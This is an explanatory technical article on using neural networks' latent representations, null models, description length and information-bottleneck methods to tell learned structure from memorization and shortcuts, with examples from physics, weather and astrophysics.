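# Using a neural network's latent representations to check whether it has learned real structure in its training data

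## What the check asks and what it must rule out

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A training procedure adjusts its parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and a high score does not reveal it. The network may have learned the regularity that generated the data, stored the examples one by one, or come to depend on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers record the numbers that the network computes between input and output, reduce them to a few quantities that a person can read, and compare those with what they already know about the source of the data.

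The difference matters in weather forecasting. Traditional forecasting models contain equations for thermodynamics and fluid dynamics. Newer machine-learned models, such as AIFS and FourCastNet, use the same gridded fields of temperature, wind and pressure as inputs and outputs, but anything they learn about how the atmosphere evolves comes from training on historical data. In a University of Reading blog post, Higgs (2026) says that such models produce forecasts faster and with comparable accuracy, then asks whether their internal logic is physically sensible or rests on spurious relationships. Past accuracy is a poor guide to the answer, because the forecasts people most need may be for storms unlike those in the historical data.

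Physicists have the same worry about the models they train on experiments and simulations. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) note that it is often unclear whether a network's hidden variables carry information about the source of the data or are artifacts. They say it is usually easy to verify a concept, where the researcher looks for a candidate chosen in advance, but usually very difficult to discover one without a candidate. Finding a match does seem easy, but it is harder to know how much evidence the match provides, and most of the difficulties below concern that.

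### Layers, activations and information

A network computes in stages, called layers. In the plain feed-forward design, layer $j$ takes the vector $x_{j-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

$$x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j),$$

where training sets the matrix $W_j$ and the vector $b_j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is $\max(0, z)$, which turns every negative entry into zero. The entries of $x_j$ are the layer's activations. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the vector of activations that such a layer computes for a given input is its latent representation of that input. In a hidden layer with 512 units, a photograph becomes a list of 512 numbers.

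None of those numbers need mean anything to a person on its own, so researchers distil the representation, which here means reducing the activations to a few readable quantities. (Machine-learning researchers also use "distillation" for training a small network to imitate a large one, which is a different thing.)

A common way to describe what a representation retains is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For an input $X$ and a representation $Z$ that take discrete values,

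$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $X$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average number still needed once $Z$ is known. If $X$ is one of four equally likely pictures, $H(X) = 2$ bits. If $Z$ shows only which of two pairs contains the picture, one bit is still needed, so $I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z) = 2 - 1 = 1$ bit. If $Z$ is an unrelated coin toss, $I(X;Z) = 0$.

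### Why accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually split their examples at random into training data, which they use to adjust the network's parameters, and test data, which they keep out of training. Success on the training data alone means very little. In the standard demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabeled all the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". They then trained the same networks with the same settings as before. No rule connected the pictures to the new labels, so the networks could only memorize the label for each picture.

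The networks learned the list. The accuracies below are in per cent, for networks trained without the usual aids to generalization (distorted copies of the training pictures and a penalty on large parameters). Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition designs, and the other two are plain stacks of layers with 512 units each.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
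|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training accuracy is nearly the same for a network that recognizes most new photographs and for one that does no better on them than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes.

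A smooth training run is also no evidence that a network has learned structure. Zhang and colleagues did not have to change the learning rate to train on random labels, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network still fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels, with no retuning. Networks even fitted random labels on pictures of pure noise, and began to converge sooner than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise pictures differ more from one another than two photographs of the same kind of object do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that optimization still works well when generalization is no better than guessing.

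In a variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily to 90% as that fraction increased. They interpret this to mean that the networks captured the remaining signal and fitted the rest by brute force. If so, one network can contain both a general rule and memorized exceptions, so finding the rule does not show that the network hasn't memorized anything.

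Test data expose pure memorization, as the last column of the table shows, but they can't rule out every other failure, because they normally come from the same source as the training data and share its accidental patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, in which a three-layer network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures where the objects were elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the stars appeared and nothing useful about their shape.

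At least three rules tell the stars from the moons in the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The location rule was correct for every picture the network saw, and no number of further test pictures from the same source would rule out any of the three. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer.

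So there are three things to keep apart, and one network may contain some of each:

- *Target structure* is the regularity in the process behind the data that the model is meant to learn, and it persists in new data.
- *Memorization* is the fitting of individual training examples without a rule that covers new ones. It fails on fresh data from the same source.
- A *shortcut* is a real regularity of the training data that predicts the answer there but fails when conditions change. It passes on fresh data from the same source.

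Researchers should test a network under changed conditions where they can, but this requires knowing which conditions to change. Randomizing the size of the objects defeats a rule that counts white pixels, but not one that uses their location. Some shortcuts are pixel patterns that are almost invisible to people, so nobody would think to vary them. For some models, such as one that forecasts the next decade's climate, the changed conditions do not exist yet. Before conditions change, researchers can examine the representation to find out which variables are available to the network, but this does not replace testing under the changed conditions.

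### Real patterns and description length

"Real structure" sounds vague, and information theory offers a way to sharpen it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes over a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a pattern in a body of data is real if some description of the data exploits it to be shorter than a plain listing, and also supports reliable prediction. Let $D$ be the data and $H$ a hypothesis about them. The condition on length is

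$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis, and $L(D)$ the cost of listing the data outright. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with a sequence of 10,000 bits that consists of "0001" repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program prints it. For a sequence of 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly have to contain the whole sequence.

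An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. Take 1,000 pictures, half of them stars and half moons, and suppose that the recipient already has the pictures and needs only the labels. Listing the labels costs one bit each, or 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a rule which takes 20 bits to state gets 95% of the labels right. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the data, Grünwald gives the appropriate length as $L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$. Each of the 950 labels that follow the rule then costs $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.074$ bits, and each of the 50 exceptions costs $-\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.32$ bits:

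$$20 + 950 \times 0.074 + 50 \times 4.32 \approx 20 + 70 + 216 = 306 \text{ bits}.$$

The rule saves about 694 bits (a few fewer if one also has to state the 5% error rate).

A lookup table, by comparison, records the label of every picture. Stating the table takes 1,000 bits and the data then need no more, so the total is again 1,000 bits. This is pure memorization, which Freeborn describes as the limit of zero compression, where the length of the hypothesis grows with the amount of data. If the labels are random, no rule will give a shorter total than the table, except by rare luck, because a code has a limited number of short codewords. Under any code fixed in advance, in which no codeword begins another, at most one in 1,024 of the possible label sequences can be encoded in ten or more fewer bits than the listing.

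The definition therefore separates structure from memorization, but not target structure from a shortcut. Suppose that the rule "top right or bottom left means star" also takes 20 bits and gets 95% of the labels right. The total is again 306 bits, so this rule saves exactly as much as a rule about shape with the same error rate. Their totals differ only when conditions change. If we use the old code on 1,000 new pictures in which location is unrelated to the label, the shape rule still needs about 286 bits for the labels. The location rule is now wrong half the time, so it needs $500 \times 0.074 + 500 \times 4.32 \approx 2{,}198$ bits for the labels, more than twice the 1,000 bits needed to list them.

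Freeborn makes the same point in a footnote, that shortcut learning compresses, and concludes that compression is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. His description of such a system as compressing "noise rather than signal" seems slightly off, because noise would change in a fresh sample from the same source and a shortcut does not. It counts as a shortcut because it fails under the particular changes the user cares about, so anyone who claims that a network has learned real structure should say which changes those are.

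The definition is awkward to apply to an actual network because $L(H)$ depends on the code chosen for hypotheses. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. The small Inception network in the table has 1,649,402 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take about 53 million bits, while the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures take only about 166,000 bits to list. Under this code, the network does not compress the labels at all, although it classifies nearly 86% of new photographs correctly. The weights must have a much shorter description, but nobody knows how to write it down.

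A prequential code is one way around this, because it never writes down the weights. The sender and the recipient agree on the network's design and training procedure, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train a network on the blocks sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, so the later blocks take fewer bits if the network learns quickly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes the total length of this code, subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the fully trained network, and treats the remainder as a measure of the complexity of what the network learned. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, this measure tracked the gap between training and test performance with correlations above 0.9. That is good evidence that description length, measured sensibly, bears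 on memorization, but it isn't evidence about shortcuts, because a shortcut that holds throughout the source also reduces the bits needed for later blocks.

Low mutual information between a layer's representation $Z$ and the input $X$ is not by itself a sign that the network found a rule. If a hidden layer only looks up the stored label of each training picture, and there are two equally common labels, its representation holds one bit about the input, the same as that of a network that has learned the rule. Yang and colleagues cite a construction of this kind, in which the encoder (the part of the network that maps an input to its representation) memorizes the training set and still appears compressive. The memorized labels are stored in the encoder, and $I(X;Z)$ for a fixed encoder does not count them. Yang and colleagues show that a full account needs an extra term for how much the encoder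 itself depends on the training data.

### The steps of the check

If neither accuracy nor compression can show whether a network has learned real structure, researchers have to look at what its representation contains. The methods differ considerably in detail, but most follow the same sequence of steps. The network that sorts stars from moons can illustrate them.

1. *Choose a layer.* Early layers tend to retain most of the picture, and later ones mostly what the output needs. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one has made many comparisons and should count them all.
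2. *Distil the representation.* A simple method is to find the two directions along which the activations vary most, and to describe each picture by its position along them. Each picture is now a point on a plane.
3. *Compare the result with something known.* Here the candidates are the shape of the object and its location. In pictures like those used for training, shape and location go together perfectly, so a quantity that tracks one will track the other equally well. The comparison needs pictures in which the two vary independently.
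4. *Run the same procedure on a null model.* A null model is a comparison system known to lack the learned structure, such as the same network with random weights, or one trained on random labels. If it gives a similar result, the result does not come from what the network learned.
5. *Test use and transfer.* A quantity can be present in a layer without having any effect on the output. Researchers test for use by an intervention, which means changing the activation and observing whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. They test for transfer by checking whether the quantity still tracks shape, and the answers stay right, when the objects appear in new places.

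People most often skip the null model. The case for including it comes partly from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects equivalent results for neural networks and adds a small experiment, which feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with random weights and no training. Some of its activations correlate "significantly" with whether the review is positive, and a probe, a small model trained to predict a known variable from activations, predicts the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

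Tests on a network with random weights can produce misleading positive results for two reasons. First, testing many combinations of layer and direction at the 5% level yields about one false positive in twenty tests, though standard statistical corrections remove these. The second problem is more troublesome. Random weights preserve information about which words occurred in a sentence, so a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which words go with praise. Its accuracy is real, but it comes from the input and the probe's own training, and comparing it with chance won't reveal this. Suppose a probe reaches 70% accuracy on a trained network, where guessing gives 50%. If a probe also reaches 68% on a random network, the first result is little evidence that the trained network learned anything relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar reports for most of the popular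 methods, including some causal methods and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned directions.

The choice of null model depends on which explanation one wants to exclude. A network with random weights excludes effects that the architecture and inputs produce without training. A network trained on shuffled labels goes further because it has been through the full training process but could only memorize arbitrary labels. Researchers also use such networks as a reference for the geometry of memorized representations. A checkpoint saved partway through training shows whether the finding appeared along with the ability it is supposed to explain. Randomly rotating the activations preserves all their information but removes any special role of individual units, so it can test claims about single units but not claims about the layer's total information.

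### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on the value of the null model. Call a model sound if it has learned the target structure, and suppose that a researcher thinks it as likely as not that a given model is sound, the alternative being that it is no better than a null model. Suppose also that 95% of sound models pass the check. If 90% of null models pass too, then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51.$$

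The researcher began at 50% and is now at 51%. If only 5% of null models pass, the same calculation gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.95.$$

The numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any such check. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is about 1.06 in the first calculation and 19 in the second. Making the check more sensitive hardly helps. If every sound model passed and 90% of null models still did, the probability would rise to only 53%. A researcher who reports a pass without the null models' pass rate therefore omits the most important number. The probability also depends on the prior odds. If only one model in ten is sound to begin with, the probability after a pass is about 68% even with the stricter check.

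Estimating the pass rate of null models often takes little compute. For example, one can shuffle the labels that a probe has to predict, or rotate the activations of one layer, without retraining the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the smallest possible p-value with $B$ null models is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible. The pass rate of sound models is harder to estimate because it requires networks whose contents are already known, and few of these exist outside toy problems.

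The calculation also assumes that a model is either sound or null, which leaves out shortcuts. Suppose the prior probabilities are 50% for a sound model, 25% for one that relies on a shortcut and 25% for one that has learned nothing general, and that their pass rates are 95%, 90% and 5%. After a pass, the probabilities are about 67%, 32% and under 2%. The pass nearly rules out a model that has learned nothing general, but it barely changes the odds of a sound model over one that relies on the shortcut, which go from 2 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1. Adding more networks with random weights would not help distinguish these two. A comparison model known to rely on the shortcut would, but a researcher can build one only after thinking of the shortcut.

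## Networks trained with a narrow layer

Researchers can distil a representation after training, or they can design the network so that its representation needs little distilling. The usual design includes a bottleneck, a layer so narrow or noisy that only some of the information can pass through it. If the output is still accurate, the few numbers in that layer contain the information required for the task, and two numbers are far easier to plot than 512.

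### Autoencoders

The simplest network with a narrow layer is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input. An encoder $e$ turns the input $x$ into a short vector of latent variables, $z = e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ turns that vector into a reconstruction, $\hat{x} = d(z)$. Training minimizes the average squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over the data and needs no labels. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, this is essentially principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Nonlinear networks can also compress data that lie along a curve or a bent surface.

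Kitagawa, Nishimura and Otsuka (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Leptonic Correlations with Flow Matching and Autoencoders*, treat accurate reconstruction as a sign of structure. They reason that if the input quantities were independent, squeezing them through a much smaller layer would lose a lot of information, so good reconstruction means that the quantities are partly redundant. They use this to look for relations among neutrino masses and related quantities, which they compute from a large sample of model parameters that fit the experiments. They warn that the relations are properties of that sample and depend on the ranges from which they drew the parameters.

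The same warning applies to autoencoders generally. In the stars and moons example, an autoencoder could save space by storing which corner an object is in and leaving out its shape. The shape can be inferred from the corner only because of how somebody arranged the pictures.

A narrow layer also limits information less strictly than its width suggests. A single real number, stored exactly, could index the whole training set (0.001 for the first picture, 0.002 for the second, and so on), and a flexible enough decoder could reproduce each picture from its number. Testing on held-out data would reveal this, but limiting the information itself requires adding noise to the layer.

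### The beta-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) does this. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every latent variable $j$, and the decoder receives $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution. Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, give a loss that, for one input with $n$ entries and $m$ latent variables, comes to

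$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the latent variables for this input is from a standard normal distribution. A latent variable with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input adds nothing to the loss, but it gives the decoder no information because it is pure noise.

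If the encoder makes one latent variable precise, with $\sigma_j = 0.1$, and its means vary across inputs with an average square of 0.99, that variable adds an average penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.99 - 1 - \ln 0.01) \approx 2.3$ nats before multiplication by $\beta$. This is about 3.3 bits, since a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The sum of these penalties over all latent variables, averaged over inputs, is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, so the network can't carry more information through the layer than this sum. The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily the sum counts in the training loss. The network is a plain VAE when $\beta = 1$ and a beta-VAE otherwise.

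People mostly use the beta-VAE to try to learn a disentangled representation, in which each latent variable tracks one underlying factor, such as speed or angle, and is little affected by the others. The KL term helps by pulling the latent variables towards independent distributions. If it is weighted too heavily, however, training can end in posterior collapse, where every latent variable is noise and the decoder ignores them all.

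### The information bottleneck

An autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reproduce the input, including scenery with no bearing on the question of interest. The information bottleneck replaces reconstruction with a target $Y$ that the researcher picks. It looks for a representation $Z$ that minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

Here $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits $Z$ keeps about the input, and $I(Z;Y)$ is the number of bits that help predict the target. A larger $\beta$ means keeping more information here but less in the beta-VAE, which often causes confusion.

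In an example with four equally likely pictures, two of stars and two of moons, the target $Y$ is the kind of object. A representation that identifies the exact picture keeps 2 bits, 1 of them about $Y$, so the objective equals $2 - \beta$. One that records only the kind of object scores $1 - \beta$, and one that records nothing scores 0. Recording only the kind of object is the best of the three for any $\beta$ above 1, and recording the exact picture is never the best. Minimizing the objective therefore removes detail that does not help with the target. As with description length, though, a shortcut that takes as few bits to store as the intended rule does equally well. For example, a representation that records only the diagonal on which the object lies also scores $1 - \beta$.

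Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training, with no such term in the loss, also compresses representations. *Understanding the role of autoencoders for stiff dynamical systems using information theory* (Vijayarangan, Uranakara and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the dispute. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that a small network with seven hidden layers first fitted the labels and then compressed its representations, and they attributed its ability to generalize to this compression. Saxe and colleagues (2018) replied that the compression came from the activation function, since functions such as the hyperbolic tangent flatten large values towards a limit. Noshad and colleagues later used a different estimator of mutual information and found compression in networks with the common $\max(0,z)$ function. The dispute is hard to settle partly because, for continuous activations without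 noise, the estimate depends on how finely one rounds them. A measured fall in $I(X;Z)$ during ordinary training is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned.

### SciNet

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, designed a network called SciNet around a simple picture of how physicists work. A physicist reduces observations to a few parameters, then answers questions from the parameters alone. SciNet has a part for each step:

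1. The encoder receives an observation, such as the first few seconds of a particle's path, and outputs a few latent variables.
2. The decoder receives those latent variables together with a question in numerical form, such as the time $t'$ at which somebody wants to know the particle's position.
3. Training compares the decoder's answer with the correct one, over many combinations of observation and question.

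The decoder never receives the observation, so any information about the particle that affects the answer has to pass through the latent variables. For a particle at constant speed, the starting position $x_0$ and the speed $v$ are enough, because $x(t') = x_0 + v t'$. The latent variables don't need to encode the time $t'$, because the decoder receives it as part of the question. Unlike an autoencoder, SciNet can discard any information about the observation that isn't needed to answer the questions. Its loss also includes a beta-VAE penalty that encourages the latent variables to be independent of one another.

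To find out how many latent variables are needed to describe a system, Iten and colleagues trained networks of different widths and looked for the width at which the error stopped falling. They tested this on qubits, the simplest quantum systems. A pure state of $n$ qubits is described by $2^n$ complex numbers, or $2^{n+1}$ real ones. Two of the real numbers are not free, because the overall size is fixed and the overall phase has no observable effect. That leaves $2^{n+1} - 2$ parameters, which is two for one qubit and six for two qubits. The prediction error dropped as the width increased to these values. When the measurements given to the encoder were not enough to determine the state, the error stayed high at every width. The test can therefore distinguish a layer that is too narrow from data that lack the necessary information.

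SciNet received a series of positions of a damped pendulum and had to predict later ones. One latent variable came to track the frequency and another the damping factor, while the activation of unneeded ones went to zero. Iten and colleagues state that SciNet worked on every example they tried, so these examples were not selected for their success.

Iten and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the physical parameters varied independently in the training data. If every pendulum with a high frequency had also had strong damping, one latent variable could have encoded both. They leave correlated parameters to later work. This is a serious limitation outside the laboratory, where causes rarely vary independently.

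In the planetary example, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. It was trained on 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. This task needed a further constraint, so the network could only add a constant to each latent variable from one week to the next. After training, the two latent variables were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

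The simulation used circular orbits, on which a planet's angle around the Sun grows by the same amount every week, so angles around the Sun satisfy the constraint. Angles seen from Earth break it because they change unevenly, and Mars at times even appears to move backwards against the stars. Any linear combination of the Sun-centred angles also changes by a constant amount each week, so the constraint can't separate the two planets.

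SciNet found suitable variables without being given them, which is impressive, but the constraint did much to determine which ones it found. The constraint reflects physicists' preference for simple laws of motion, and Iten and colleagues describe SciNet as using heliocentric angles "when forced" to find a simple time evolution. The angles are also not a theory of gravity, and another model predicts planetary motion well without having learned Newton's law. *Joint Parameter Discovery and Generative Modeling of Dynamic Systems* (2021) adds that SciNet has no built-in physical constraints and can make physically inconsistent predictions.

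### A pendulum on video

SciNet's training data came from simulations. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional experimental data*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) used video of a real pendulum, a rigid rod that could swing or go all the way round. They had 1,200 one-second videos and reduced each frame to 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers. Only two numbers are needed to describe the pendulum's state, the angle $\theta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$.

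Their method takes two short windows of frames, an earlier one $X$ and a slightly later one $Y$, and compresses both with the same encoder into $Z_X$ and $Z_Y$. The objective is

$$I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) - \beta\, I(Z_X;Z_Y),$$

so the latent variables should keep little about the frames but predict one another well. The network never reconstructs a pixel and never receives the true angle. Martini and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100, which makes the compression terms weak and leaves most of the limiting to the width of the layer.

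To estimate $I(Z_X;Z_Y)$, a second network predicts the small change from $Z_X$ to $Z_Y$, and the estimate depends on how well this prediction identifies the true future in a batch of 1,024 candidates. The estimate therefore cannot exceed $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits, which was enough for the pendulum. It rose when the width went from one to two and then levelled off, and it did the same when the window went from one frame to two. Two is the correct value for both, since the pendulum's state has two coordinates and a velocity takes two frames to see.

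The two-dimensional latent space also had the right layout. The angle varied around a ring, and the angular velocity varied with distance from the centre. Small swings formed loops around the resting state, and full rotations went around the hole in the middle. Martini and colleagues call this unexpected because the predictive term does not favour any particular shape. They do not claim that the network learned periods or conserved quantities accurately.

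A small probe trained on the latent variables recovered the angle $\theta$ to within 0.28° in the best of ten training runs, but this is weak evidence that the network had organized the pendulum's states correctly. The angle is visible in a single frame, and the probe could recover it after the network had trained on only four to eight videos, whereas the latent space was still distorted with 64. A probe might even recover the angle from an untrained encoder, but Martini and colleagues do not report that comparison.

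The angular velocity is better evidence. As a null model, some networks went through the same training but received only one frame, so they could not detect motion. Their error for angular velocity was large, which rules out the possibility that the probe merely infers the velocity from the position. The error fell sharply with two frames, though accurate recovery took about 256 videos. The comparison does not show whether two frames passed through random weights would do nearly as well.

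The objective also risks rewarding irrelevant features, because it favours anything that persists from the earlier window to the later one. If the lighting had differed from video to video, it would have helped match each window with its own future, so training would have favoured storing it. These videos had no such variation, so the experiment does not test this risk.

### Why latent coordinates are not unique

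Even a network that has learned exactly the right structure need not store $\theta$ and $\omega$ themselves. Let $h$ be any smooth invertible function, and replace the latent vector $z$ by $z' = h(z)$. Nothing is lost, because $h^{-1}$ recovers the old vector, and therefore

$$I(X; h(Z)) = I(X;Z).$$

If an invertible function $h$ is applied to the latent representation, a decoder that starts by applying $h^{-1}$ gives the same outputs. Martini and colleagues point out that physicists have the same freedom in choosing coordinates for a system's states. Because of this freedom, two networks, or two training runs of one network, can learn the same thing and have latent representations that look quite different when plotted. Martini and colleagues used probes to get around this, but a probe needs a known variable, so this test isn't available for an unfamiliar system.

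Requiring the latent variables to be independent does not remove the freedom. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables and define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new pair is also independent and standard normal. If $z_1$ was a pendulum's frequency and $z_2$ its damping (suitably scaled), each new variable mixes the two, and no statistic of the data could be used to identify the original pair.

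Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is a general obstacle. For any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every variable with every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. If the decoder changes to match, the distribution of the data also stays the same. No method can therefore be guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabeled data alone. Finding them also requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. SciNet has a strong one, because its latent variables must change by a constant amount each week. This excludes the square of a planet's angle, for example, but still allows linear mixtures of the two angles.

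### Airfoils and repeated training runs

The theorem concerns individual coordinates, but a representation may have an organization that survives a change of coordinates. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) tested this by training autoencoders on data on airfoils (wing cross-sections) several times from different random weights, with no loss term to encourage disentanglement.

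The easiest data were 55 pressure curves from a linear theory of very thin airfoils. The curves varied with the angle of attack (the angle at which the airfoil meets the air) and the camber, or curvature. The latent coordinates differed across four runs, but in each run the latent space was a distorted copy of the same plot of angle against camber. Rotating and reflecting the copy to match the plot left normalized errors of 0.16 to 0.35. Allowing stretching and shearing as well reduced the errors to about 0.003 or less.

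PCA gave the same picture, however. Tognaccini and colleagues take this as confirmation that autoencoders and PCA agree in linear cases. That is fair, but the agreement also means that the organization was already in the pressure curves and that a much simpler compression preserves it. They found the same agreement on a harder example, where both the autoencoder's single latent variable and the first principal component followed the lowest pressure in the flow rather than the angle of attack.

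The more interesting data came from 124 simulations of turbulent flow around four symmetric airfoils, at angles from 0° to 30°. As the angle increases, the lift rises, collapses when the airfoil stalls, and then partly recovers. The simulations differed in only two settings, the airfoil's angle and its thickness. Tognaccini and colleagues trained a network with two latent variables, then tried to predict each physical quantity with a linear formula in those variables. The table gives $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that the formula reproduces on cases left out of the fit.

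| Training run | Angle of attack | Thickness | Lift | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.909 | 0.288 | 0.773 | 0.891 |
| b | 0.876 | 0.128 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| c | 0.935 | 0.279 | 0.827 | 0.903 |
| d | 0.908 | 0.200 | 0.842 | 0.886 |

The latent variables follow drag much more closely than thickness, although thickness was an input to the simulations and drag was an output. Tognaccini and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may organize its representation by the physical response of the system rather than by the parameters used to generate the data.

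The numbers support this only weakly. The angle of attack, which is also a setting, scores higher than drag in all four runs, and Tognaccini and colleagues acknowledge that drag's score may be partly due to the angle. Testing this would require checking whether the latent variables still predict drag once the angle is accounted for. Thickness also changes the flow comparatively little, so a loss based on reconstruction error gives it little weight. The $R^2$ comes from a linear formula, so a low value does not show that thickness is missing from the latent space. Plots of the latent space reproduce the effect of thickness on stall, so thickness is probably encoded there nonlinearly.

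In another experiment, they separated the effects of viscosity. They first trained two latent variables on flows without viscosity, then kept those two fixed and trained a third on viscous flows as well. Setting the third variable to zero made the decoder output a flow without viscosity, and restoring it produced a correction to the pressure that agreed well with an independent calculation. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the decoder uses the variable in the expected way. The separation itself is less of a discovery, since the training scheme was designed to produce it.

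The size of the third variable was also roughly proportional to $Re^{-1/4}$, where the Reynolds number $Re$ measures how weak viscosity is relative to the motion of the fluid. The exponent depends on how the network stores the variable, so it shouldn't be read as a law of nature. If the network had stored the variable's square, it would hold the same information, but the exponent would be $-1/2$. Tognaccini and colleagues say much the same, and base their claim on the variable's steady fall as the Reynolds number rises, which is true of both versions.

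The reply to Locatello and colleagues is sound but limited, and Tognaccini and colleagues don't claim to contradict the theorem. Agreement across random starts rules out an accident of one training run but not a shortcut, because every run uses the same data, and if one network learns a cue, the others often will too. Tognaccini and colleagues leave comparisons with null models to future work.

### Reading latent variables with mutual information

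A linear formula can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Mutual information avoids this problem because rescaling or bending one latent variable does not change how many bits it carries about a physical quantity, as long as the change is invertible. Astrophysicists have used mutual information to interpret networks trained on dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter within which galaxies form. Simulated halos of very different masses have similarly shaped density profiles (density as a function of distance from the centre), and nobody fully understands why.

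In *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, Lucie-Smith and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress the three-dimensional density around a halo's centre into a few latent variables and predict the halo's density profile from them. They then estimated the mutual information between each latent variable and the true density at each radius, which shows where in the halo each variable is informative. One latent variable accounted for most of the variation within the virial radius, the conventional boundary of a halo. In a network whose profiles extended further out, a third latent variable was informative only about the outskirts.

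They checked that interpretation by training another network to predict profiles only out to the virial radius. This network also allowed three latent variables, but the third carried no significant information, as expected if the third variable in the first network described the outskirts. The latent variables had only about 0.01 nats of mutual information with one another, which is good evidence that they are close to independent. This does not show that they are the true physical factors, because the rotated pair in the example above is also independent.

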